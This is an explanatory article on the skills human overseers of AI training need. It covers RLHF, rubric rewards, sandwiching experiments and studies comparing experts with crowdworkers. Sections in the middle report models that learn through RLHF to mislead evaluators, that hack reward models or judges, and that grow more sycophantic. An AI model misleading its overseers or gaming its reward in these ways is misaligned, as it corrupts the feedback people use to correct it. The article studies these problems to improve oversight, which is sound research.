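# How much skill human overseers of AI training need

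## What overseers of AI training do, and which skills the work calls on

Developers train an AI system such as ChatGPT in stages. In the longest stage, a language model learns to predict text from books and the internet, and nobody grades what it writes. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but has no particular tendency to give useful or accurate answers. Developers therefore adjust it using information about which answers are good, and much of that information has come from people. An overseer is someone whose judgements of a system's outputs are used to train or correct it.

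Some overseers are crowdworkers, whom developers recruit through online platforms for short paid tasks, usually without checking credentials. Others are specialists such as doctors, lawyers or programmers. Whether a job needs a specialist depends on what the overseer has to decide and how much help they get in deciding.

Suppose a patient who takes simvastatin, a common cholesterol drug, asks a chatbot whether it is safe to start clarithromycin, an antibiotic. The model produces two answers. Answer A is yes, provided the patient takes the antibiotic at breakfast and the simvastatin at bedtime. Answer B is no, because the antibiotic blocks the enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, which can then build up and damage muscle. It includes advice to ask the prescriber about pausing simvastatin or choosing another antibiotic. B is right. Spacing the doses does not help, because the antibiotic keeps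 blocking the enzyme between doses. A doctor and a bookkeeper each have to say which answer is better.

### One judgement on its way through RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to turn such a choice into a change in the model. It trains the model to produce outputs that people are likely to prefer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces the method to Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained agents for Atari games and robotics on people's choices between pairs of behaviours. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied it to large language models with InstructGPT.

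In their recipe, people first write good answers, called demonstrations, and the model learns to imitate them. An annotator (an overseer who labels, ranks or grades outputs directly) then compares the two answers about simvastatin and picks one. The bookkeeper might pick answer B despite never being able to write it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, presents comparison as a way to avoid having annotators write perfect responses themselves.

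The comparison then becomes a dataset entry that records the question, the two answers and which one the annotator chose. In its simplest form, the entry doesn't record why the annotator chose that answer or how sure they were, so a doctor's considered choice looks the same as a bookkeeper's lucky guess.

From many such entries the developers train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs in place of a person. The usual assumption, which goes back to work on rankings by Bradley and Terry in 1952, is that the chance of B beating A depends only on the difference between their scores, r(B) and r(A):

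P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the chance that an annotator prefers B is 50%. If B leads by one point, it is 73%, and if B leads by two points, it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, so a vote for B raises r(B) and lowers r(A). The vote also shifts the scores of similar answers, including answers about other drugs that no annotator read.

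No person has to read anything in the last step. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Training roughly maximises r(answer) − β × drift, where r is the reward model's score, drift measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved, and β sets how much drift counts.

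The annotator's job is the same in several variants of RLHF. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, in which developers collect all the comparisons beforehand, from online RLHF, in which they keep collecting them as the model changes. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

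### Where people enter training today

Some work needs no annotator because a program can check the answer to a maths problem against a key, or run code against tests, and assign the reward. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gives the game of Go as the extreme case. The program AlphaGo Zero learned to play better than any human with wins and losses as its only training signal. Cotra calls a task "fuzzy" when it has no adequate signal of this kind, as with giving advice about drugs.

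On fuzzy tasks, a model can pick the winner of each pair instead of a person, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In Constitutional AI, a version that Anthropic developed, the model follows a written list of principles when it chooses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers both in its chapter on human feedback. People still write the principles, but they make far fewer individual comparisons.

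Much of the newer work for people involves rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. Josh Dzieza explains in a 2026 feature, excerpted on the blog beSpacific, that AI companies are together paying professionals billions of dollars to write down what a good job looks like, because nobody has an objective test for good financial analysis or advertising copy.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. Each criterion carries a weight, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. An AI grader marks each criterion as present or absent. The reward is the weight of the good things present plus the weight of the bad things absent, divided by the total weight. For the simvastatin question a doctor might write:

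- advises against combining the two drugs (5)
- names the risk of muscle damage (3)
- sends the patient back to the prescriber (2)
- claims that spacing the doses solves the problem (−4)

Answer B scores 14 out of 14, and answer A scores 0. An answer that advised against the combination and referred the patient to the prescriber, but did not mention muscles, would score 11 out of 14, or 0.79.

The doctor writes this once, and a machine applies it as often as training requires. An experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria each, about 3,000 in all. AI grading for the whole training run cost about $12. The model's average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then slipped. It improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, but some criteria about content and facts stayed unresolved.

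Rubrics also divide the work by skill. It takes a doctor to know that a rubric should include muscle damage as a side effect. Somebody should also check the AI grader, for instance whether it gives credit for muscle damage when an answer mentions side effects only vaguely. That takes close reading, which a bookkeeper with no medical training could do.

Models are starting to write rubrics too. In the pipeline of *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models propose criteria and a later step merges them. A program then checks whatever it can match exactly, and an AI judge handles the rest. Rubrics written by human experts are still used, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes training models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters on them.

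Overseers of AI training have varied backgrounds. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, a company that supplies them to AI developers, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 by its own count. They grade AI work such as financial memos and legal briefs against detailed rubrics, and advertised pay ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) relayed reports that OpenAI was working with Juilliard music students and former investment bankers. Other contractors create the tasks AI agents practise on, including the problem, the reference answer, and the files and software the agent will use.

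### What the word "expertise" runs together

Developers who advertise for experts usually want domain expertise, which is knowledge of the subject at hand. The doctor knows what clarithromycin does to the enzyme and sees at once that answer A is wrong. An overseer who has two bare answers and no time to look anything up has no good substitute for this knowledge. But domain expertise is narrow. Irving and Askell (2019) write in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that judging whether an injury amounts to malpractice may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law, and that some questions may call for more fields than any one person knows.

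Judging skill is the ability to tell good arguments from bad ones in an unfamiliar subject, and the bookkeeper may be very good at it. Answer B gives a mechanism, while Answer A gives a timetable without explaining why it would help. A good judge notices this and leans towards B, but only tentatively, since a wrong answer may include an invented mechanism. Irving and Askell stress that judging skill is distinct from knowledge and suggest, as an idea to test, that this skill might carry over between fields where knowledge does not. They also mention evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts, which is a reason not to infer judging skill from credentials.

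Overseers need to read answers carefully and in full, whatever their expertise. If two answers to a medical question shared three paragraphs and differed in one sentence about timing, a careful bookkeeper could catch the difference where a tired doctor missed it. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes what AI companies want as editorial work, judging whether text is clear, accurate and well structured, which is largely a matter of care and attention. Overseers also need to do the work themselves, because a company gains nothing from a doctor's training if the doctor submits a chatbot's opinion. In September 2026, Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* relayed a 404 Media report that several contractors on OpenAI training work had lost their jobs for handing it to AI.

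Overseers also need calibration, which means knowing when they don't know. A bookkeeper who recognizes that a question is beyond them is more useful than one who guesses with confidence, but only if the task lets them record "can't tell". A forced choice between A and B doesn't capture that uncertainty. Doctors need calibration too, perhaps most of all just outside their own specialty, where they know enough to feel sure but may still be wrong.

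The last skill is resistance to persuasion. Suppose answer A had added, in a warm and confident tone, that pharmacists give this advice every day. The claim is false, but it would win votes. Persuasion differs from a gap in the overseer's knowledge because it comes from the answer itself, and training can strengthen it by rewarding whatever wording wins. Irving and Askell warn of advanced systems whose answers sound plausible but are wrong in ways that are hard to see. They say this requires no intent to deceive, because a system that learns from human judgements might have no notion of truth apart from which answers people call best.

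### The expertise gap and the sandwiching design

The expertise gap is the difference between what a system knows or can do and what its overseer knows or can do. It depends on both the overseer and the question. The bookkeeper faces a wide gap on simvastatin and the doctor faces none, but the doctor may also face one on an obscure drug interaction.

Cotra illustrated the problem with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It had learned from a vast amount of text about illness, probably enough to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it wrote like a random internet user. How could people who understand less about medicine than the model get its best advice, and how would they know they had succeeded?

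In an experiment on this, somebody has to know the right answer to score the result. Cotra's solution, called sandwiching, is to pick a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to oversee the model well enough to match what the more capable group would have achieved. Cotra proposed having people who cannot code oversee a coding model, laypeople oversee answers in economics or physics, and people who know only one language oversee translation with a dictionary. They might get help from AI assistants that explain terms and fetch papers, a way of splitting the problem among many people, simpler explanations from the model, or better training for the overseers.

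In the running example, a group of bookkeepers would train a model to answer questions about drug interactions, and doctors would grade it afterwards. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) require that the non-experts use no help from the experts, not even anything the experts wrote earlier, and that the experts take part only at the end of each round. If the bookkeepers used a doctor's checklist in training, we would learn little from their success about cases in which no doctor knows the answer. The non-experts aim for "justified confidence", which means getting the task right and having good grounds for believing they did.

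Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design for their own first trial, which found that chatting with an unreliable AI assistant raised non-experts' accuracy. They replaced expert graders with multiple-choice questions that had known answers. On each task, they also excluded one of the five participants for doing too well alone. On specialised exam questions, the excluded person scored 84% without help and the other four scored 57%. A non-expert in this design is therefore anyone who lacks something the model can supply, whatever their credentials. For the other task, they created this gap by giving people only five minutes for questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. This handicap is milder than that of the bookkeeper, who may not know which facts matter, because a hurried reader would understand the missing facts on seeing them.

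A commenter on Cotra's post was sceptical of sandwiching and pointed out that business has faced the same problem for centuries. A business owner knows what they want from a contract and a lawyer knows contract law, yet the pair usually produce a worse contract than an owner who is also a lawyer would. Cotra granted that the problem might be hard to solve without new ideas, but thought that trying to solve it could prompt them. A deeper difficulty is that sandwiching relies on experts who are more capable than the model, and there will be none once a model outdoes every human. Cotra thinks that techniques which had worked across many subjects, and for people at many levels of ability, would have no particular reason to fail just past the level of the best human. This argument is reasonable for a small step, but weaker if more capable models are also more persuasive, because the overseer's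 task then changes in kind as the gap widens.

### Questions of taste and value

Doctors can grade the simvastatin answers because one of them is wrong. But suppose an 85-year-old woman asks whether to keep taking the drug when it makes her legs ache. A doctor can estimate how far it lowers her risk of a heart attack, but she has to decide how much aching that is worth. A doctor who prefers the answer "keep taking it" is reporting partly a fact and partly a preference. Irving and Askell doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the two when building a model of what people want. They also expect that people would still disagree about some questions of what is good even with unlimited knowledge and time to think.

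Some overseers judge matters of taste, where there may be hardly any fact to report. Mercor pays poets $150 an hour, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an interview with the company's chief executive, who has a stake in expert judgement being valued highly. The interview also covers whether AI should preserve the aesthetic standards of past eras or those of the present. Two accomplished poets could rank the same pair of poems in opposite orders, and no answer key would show which of them was the more skilled overseer. Overseers still need to be careful and consistent, but someone has to choose whose standards they apply, and expertise in poetry does not settle that choice.

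Another commenter on Cotra's post saw sandwiching as limited because people broadly agree on what makes medical advice good, so success there would leave the harder ethical questions unanswered. A different commenter replied, in effect, that the values that matter most are too obvious for anyone to list as moral questions, such as that an AI shouldn't give a user a heart attack in the hope that they fall on the positive feedback button. If that is right, ordinary people are well qualified to supply the values, but they lack the knowledge to see when an answer violates them.

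That is close to the position of the bookkeeper, who wants the patient to come to no harm but does not know the pharmacology. A rubric by a doctor or an AI assistant that looks up the enzyme could fill that gap. In debate, an opposing AI system might point out that spacing the doses changes nothing, and in amplification, AI assistants would answer smaller questions that help answer the large one. Each arrangement still relies on the bookkeeper for something, even if only close reading or resisting a charming answer. Any way of overseeing AI training therefore raises the question of what the person must supply and what the method can supply instead.

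## How an overseer's mistakes pass into the trained model

Whether a wrong vote on the simvastatin question harms the trained model depends largely on whether other annotators make the same mistake. If a tired doctor clicks answer A by accident, the next doctor will probably not do the same, and the other votes will outweigh the error. But if answer A sounds better to nearly everyone who has not studied pharmacology, bookkeepers will choose it repeatedly, and the reward model will learn to score advice to space the doses highly.

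### Random errors

Suppose careful annotators would choose answer B over answer A with probability p, and that each annotator records the opposite of what they meant with probability e, whatever the question. A vote for B then comes either from someone who meant B and made no slip or from someone who meant A and slipped. In the noise model that Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) use in *Provably Robust DPO*, the share of votes for B is therefore

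(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If B leads by one point in the Bradley–Terry model, the probability p that B is preferred is 73%. Annotators who err 10% of the time will choose B in 68.4% of votes, and those who err 30% of the time will choose it in 59.2%. B still gets a majority in both cases, but its lead over 50% falls from 23 percentage points to 18.4 with the 10% error rate and 9.2 with the 30% rate.

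If annotators err at rate e, their errors multiply the margin between the two vote shares by 1 − 2e. Chance variation in a vote share falls with the square root of the number of votes, so detecting a margin half as wide takes four times as many votes. The number of labels needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)². Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same factor for a version of direct preference optimization that corrects for the errors. Annotators who err 10% of the time need about 1.6 times as many labels as annotators who make no errors. At an error rate of 30% they need about 6.3 times as many, and at 40% they need 25 times as many. At 50% the votes are random, so no number of labels is enough.

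Random errors also shrink the gaps between scores. A reward model fitted to the 59.2% vote share would put B ahead by 0.37 points instead of one, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model would then hold back more of the improvement. Developers who know the error rate, e, can correct for this. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 comparisons with the winner and loser swapped in about 40% of them. The average positivity score reached 0.88 with ordinary direct preference optimization and 0.99 with a training formula adjusted for the error rate, the same as with clean labels.

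Reward models tolerate a good deal of random error in their labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced growing shares of the labels with random ones and tested how well the reward model still ranked better answers above worse ones. The model scored 0.804 with 25% random labels, 0.757 with 50% and 0.722 with 75%, then dropped to 0.532, near chance, when every label was random. A random label is correct about half the time, so even with 75% random labels, only about 37% were wrong. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions. Results still improved along the same curve as with clean labels, although in theory the curve should begin only at a larger number of comparisons.

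To study how errors affect the final model, researchers mostly use automatic checkers instead of people, because they can set a checker's error rate exactly. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Python programs, using a checker they had deliberately made unreliable. They describe the checker by a number J, the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If it rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones at the same rate e, J equals 1 − 2e, the factor from the label formula. The model's accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. Their theory predicts that as long as J stays positive, errors change how fast the model learns but not how good it ends up.

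Real training runs stop at some point, so slower learning can still mean a worse model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers. One model reached 72% on a maths test after training with the reward reversed on 40% of questions, against 76% with correct rewards, but another model collapsed when the reward was reversed on 30%. The review also reports a comparison by Rad and colleagues of faulty checkers that all had a J of 0.3. A checker that mostly erred by accepting wrong programs led to a final score of 14.6, and one that mostly erred by rejecting right programs led to 16.0, compared with 20.8 for a perfect checker. This hints that an overseer who is too easily satisfied does more harm than one who is too strict, though the difference is small.

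Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 600 examples from a dataset in which people had translated plain-English questions into database queries. They found and corrected errors in 372 of them, or 62%. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. They also explain some earlier optimism about bad labels. Models in a previous experiment had learned well from answers that were supposedly all wrong, but at least 16% of those answers were right. Human errors in this kind of work tend to cluster where a question is ambiguous or the data are confusing, rather than occur at random, so a second annotator may well repeat them.

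### Errors that overseers share

A systematic error is a mistake that many overseers make in the same direction. On the questions it affects, the group's error rate e is above 50%, so 1 − 2e is negative and most labels favor the wrong answer. More labels then only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong ranking.

Training can also make the mistake far more common. Imagine a model that answers 80% of 1,000 health questions correctly and the rest with confident errors. Overseers prefer the right answer on 950 of the questions, but always prefer the confident wrong answer on the other 50. Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer four points above the other one in every case, and that β, the weight on drift, is 1. The language model then does best by multiplying the odds of each preferred answer by exp(4), or about 55.

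| Questions | Right before training | Right after | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 that overseers judge well | 760 | 946 | 760 | 946 |
| 50 that they judge badly | 40 | 3 | 10 | 47 |
| All 1,000 | 80% | 95% | 77% | 99% |

The model has improved overall, and a developer who had the same overseers test it would find that they approved of almost every answer. But on the 50 questions, it has gone from 40 right answers to 3. Collecting ten times as many labels would not change the table, and a smaller drift penalty would leave even fewer right answers. Random errors do not have this effect because the right answer keeps its lead on every question, so harder training makes it more likely. The example also makes the optimistic assumption that the damage stays within the 50 questions. A reward model that has learned to favour a confident tone may favour it on other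 questions too.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is mistaken. Their proof assumes unlimited comparisons, so the bias would survive any amount of labelling. Light training increases agreement with a false belief when agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the annotators' choices, this happens exactly when annotators favour agreement on average, with strong preferences counting for more than weak ones. Training has little to amplify if the starting model almost never gives the agreeing answer.

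They then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged what the model had said. For each prompt, they compared the scores of 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

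Annotators might favour agreement out of politeness, but Shapira and colleagues also suggest that a lack of expertise could contribute, because an annotator who shares the user's misconception will mistake agreement for accuracy. They conjecture that this problem is worst when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds changes in the raters' state as another source of bias that a reward model can absorb.

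A shared error does harm only if the model can produce whatever triggers it and earns more reward by doing so than by answering properly. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues with deliberately faulty arithmetic checkers. When the checker rewarded any answer containing the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound checker. When it rewarded any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

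*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) provides a counterexample in which software tests let some faulty programs through. Training did not make such programs more common, because the tests still separated right from wrong on average. But a good average can hide concentrated errors. In the same experiment, close to half of the reward for wrongly accepted programs went to real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks. The overseers in the worked example are also good on average, judging 95% of the questions correctly.

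In judge hacking, a trained system exploits weaknesses in its judge, which can be a person or a model, and raises its score without improving its answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, attribute the hacking to systematic errors in the judge and expect a similar problem when people can no longer evaluate a system's outputs accurately. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed near 20%. The answers that fool a judge can look ordinary. One in Wang (2026), *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, worked through a word problem correctly until the last line, where it gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

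### Evidence from human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that RLHF could have this effect on people. The researchers tested models on two tasks before and after RLHF. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 readers through the freelance platform Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could write and run their own tests.

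For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of the same kind of argument and the other on general comparisons of chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. The evaluators then judged outputs on 250 questions per task without knowing which model had produced each one.

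| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Real accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, the readers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance. If a developer had used those judgements for another round of training, 1 − 2e would have been negative.

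RLHF had made the outputs harder to judge. Arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and backed by more convincing invented evidence. Wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a student thought to write. The evaluators had not become lazier, since readers used the full three minutes in both conditions and students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

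The study by Wen and colleagues is limited evidence about how much overseers' skill matters, because all the evaluators had relevant experience and the researchers did not compare people of different ability. More capable evaluators might have been misled less often, or the model might have learned subtler ways to mislead them.

A later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, also casts doubt on the size of the effect. They inspected the original study's code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to settle the answer. The language model therefore often couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models, which were never given the stories, could respond only to how plausible an argument sounded. The code also truncated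 roughly a third of the programming problem descriptions.

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model, but they restored the full stories, used a newer language model and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model did little better than guessing, but the reward hacking did not return. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations.

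The original experiment still shows that people can do worse at judging a model after it has trained on a flawed proxy for their approval, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF causes this. Even the faulty setup is informative in one way, because a reward model without access to the story is like a bookkeeper comparing two medical answers with no other information, in that both have to go by how the argument sounds.

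Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and other evidence supports this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

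### What more labels can buy

If errors are random, more labels can substitute for skill. One label from an annotator who errs 10% of the time is worth up to four from an annotator who errs 30% of the time, so a developer may reasonably choose whichever option costs less. Extra labels can make up for slips, lapses of attention and honest guesses, as long as the group is right more often than wrong on each kind of question. Majority voting works on the same principle and has the same limit.

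When annotators don't know the answer, the group's error rate can be above or below that limit, depending on how they choose. Suppose only one annotator in five knows that spacing the doses doesn't help. If the other four guess at random, the group's error rate is 40%, and 25 times as many labels will recover the right answer. If all four choose answer A because it sounds confident, 80% of the votes are wrong and extra labels only reinforce the mistake. So an overseer who lacks calibration would do less damage by guessing at random than by trusting a misleading cue, even though they know equally little in both cases.

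Developers can also correct for a shared bias if they know what it is. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but to apply it developers must be able to detect reliably when an answer agrees with the user's mistake. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what evaluators believed the system had done, so that developers can interpret feedback that rests on a false belief. They also analyse when such a model would still leave the evaluators' values ambiguous. Both approaches need information that the votes alone do not contain. For questions about drug interactions, some of this information could come from a sample of answers that doctors have checked.

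## Experts and crowdworkers compared as annotators

Having doctors check a sample of answers can correct the bookkeepers' votes only if the doctors are right more often than the bookkeepers, as they clearly would be on simvastatin. For other kinds of work, researchers have measured the difference between experts and less qualified people by giving both groups the same items. It ranges from about one point out of 100 on a simple language task to about thirty on graduate-level science.

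Comparing experts with crowdworkers requires a standard for judging whose labels are correct. The best standard is a fact hidden from the annotators, such as whether a person or a machine wrote a story. Where no such fact exists, researchers usually use labels that other experts have agreed on. This biases the result towards experts, because people with the same training share conventions as well as knowledge, and a crowdworker who breaks a convention is marked wrong.

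### Sentiment in restaurant reviews

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether expertise matters in labelling German restaurant reviews, where it should matter little because anyone who reads German can tell whether a diner liked the food. The study used 1,000 sentences and four kinds of annotator: crowdworkers from the platform Prolific, computer science students, a PhD student with experience of this kind of labelling, and Gemma 3, an open-weight language model from Google. Three crowdworkers and three students labelled each sentence, Gemma labelled it five times, and the study used the majority label from each of these sets.

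The task came in two versions. In the first, annotators chose what each opinion was about (food, service, ambience, price or the restaurant in general) and whether it was positive, negative, neutral or conflicting. In the second, they also marked the exact words naming the thing reviewed. Donhauser and colleagues then trained several models on each group's labels and tested them on 924 other sentences labelled by two experienced annotators. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a model misses opinions or finds ones that aren't there.

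| Task and trained model | Crowdworkers' labels | Students' labels | Gemma's labels | Expert's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category only, BERT classifier | 77.0 | 77.8 | 77.4 | 78.3 |
| Category only, Llama 3.1 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 86.4 |
| Exact words too, MvP (built on T5) | 51.3 | 56.8 | 60.7 | 64.0 |
| Exact words too, Llama 3.1 | 65.5 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 71.5 |

Across the four models in the first version, the expert's labels beat the crowdworkers' by at most 1.3 points. In the second version, they led by 5 to 13 points. Crowdworkers often marked phrases that were too long, or split one phrase into several. A label passed the vote only if most annotators had marked the same words, so many opinions that crowdworkers understood perfectly well were probably lost because their markings differed slightly.

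Some of this gap comes from knowledge of the rules. Where a phrase begins and ends is partly a convention, and the two annotators who made the test labels settled many such cases, such as how to treat job titles, by discussing them as they worked. The expert had helped to curate the original dataset and reviewed its existing labels instead of labelling from scratch, keeping 1,333 and changing or removing 102. A crowdworker who had practised the same conventions might have closed much of the gap.

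### Stories and translations

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, had a better standard for comparison because they knew who had written each story. They took 200 short stories by Reddit users and 200 by GPT-2, whose stories tended to drift from their prompts within a few lines. Three English teachers and a changing group of crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the stories from 1 to 5 without knowing that a machine had written half. The crowdworkers came from English-speaking countries and had good approval records.

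The teachers gave the human stories an average of 3.82 for relevance to the prompt and GPT-2's stories 2.54. The crowdworkers gave GPT-2's stories 3.44 and the human stories between 3.46 and 3.71, depending on which day the researchers ran the task, so the gap was as small as 0.02. The teachers also saw a clear gap in coherence, while the crowdworkers saw a small or doubtful one. Neither group rated the human stories higher on grammar, where GPT-2 was already competent.

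Perhaps less of this difference came from the teachers' expertise in English than it seems. About 42% of the crowd's ratings came from people who typically spent under 40 seconds reading a story and giving it four ratings. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle their standards, while most crowdworkers rated only one or two. The experiment therefore compared teachers who read the stories and had practice rating them with crowdworkers who had little practice and often didn't read the stories. A careful reader with no teaching background might well have noticed that a story had strayed from its prompt.

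Crowdworkers also improved a lot when they saw a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt side by side. On average, they then rated the human stories 3.49 for relevance and the GPT-2 stories 2.70. Annotators in RLHF usually compare two answers, so this result suggests that studies of single ratings overstate how much expertise that task needs.

Later work supports the teachers' ratings. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) describes a similar experiment in which three other teachers rated a random mixture of human and GPT-2 stories and again preferred the human ones on everything but grammar. The survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites findings that crowdworkers tend to judge a text's form more than its content, and that they find usefulness and repetition especially hard to assess. The simvastatin question requires annotators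 to focus on content, since answer A's form is fine.

Annotators can't judge a translation through careful attention alone, because they also need to understand the original. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-evaluated machine and human translations from a 2020 competition. One group of professional translators marked every error in each passage. Most minor errors counted for 1 point, major errors for 5, and a passage too garbled to correct for 25. A second group of professionals and a group of crowdworkers each scored the passages from 0 to 6. The table shows where selected translations ranked among the ten for each language pair.

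| Translation | Professionals, marking errors | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Crowdworkers, 0–6 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, standard human translation | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| English to German, human paraphrase | 3rd | 3rd | 5th |
| Chinese to English, human translation A | 1st | 1st | 2nd |
| Chinese to English, human translation B | 2nd | 2nd | 7th |
| Chinese to English, THUNLP (machine) | 7th | 7th | 1st |

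The two groups of professionals agreed on nearly everything, although they used different methods. The crowdworkers used the same scale as the second group but ranked the entries differently, so the difference came mostly from the people. The crowdworkers also hardly distinguished between entries. Their average scores for the ten German translations fell within half a point of one another, while the professionals' spanned 1.8 points.

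Some of the disorder in the crowdworkers' ratings is noise, because each passage got one crowd rating and three professional ones. Their low rating of the German paraphrase suggests a worse problem, systematic error. Linguists had reworded an existing translation as freely as they could while keeping its meaning, and Freitag and colleagues think the crowdworkers marked it down because they prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. A model trained on such ratings would learn to translate word for word.

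### Specialist questions

The strongest evidence for the value of domain expertise comes from tests of careful, capable people who lack the relevant knowledge. For *GPQA*, Rein and colleagues (2023) had specialists write hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the question's field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they could search the web freely and typically spent more than half an hour on each question.

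Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. On a scale where guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100, the experts scored 53 and the outsiders 12, so capable people who searched for half an hour did only a little better than guessing.

The outsiders were far better placed than a crowdworker with 40 seconds, so their failure is stronger evidence about the effect of knowledge than the story experiment. But Rein and colleagues wanted questions that people couldn't answer with a search engine, and the gap between experts and outsiders is probably narrower on ordinary professional questions. A bookkeeper who searched for simvastatin and clarithromycin would find the warning within a minute. The outsiders also saw answer options without explanations, whereas annotators usually see answers that give reasons, which may help or mislead them.

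The experts missed about a third of the questions in their own fields. Even after the researchers discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognized afterwards, their accuracy was only 74%.

More recent projects have professionals assess AI work directly, usually without comparing them with crowdworkers. *GDPval* (2025) compares the quality, speed and cost of work by industry experts and frontier models on tasks with economic value. In OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians decide whether an AI system's answer to a health question meets a given criterion. Without a comparison group, such projects can't show how much better professionals are than other annotators, but they can show how much professionals agree. If doctors often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, a label from one doctor isn't guaranteed to be correct.

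### How to read an agreement figure

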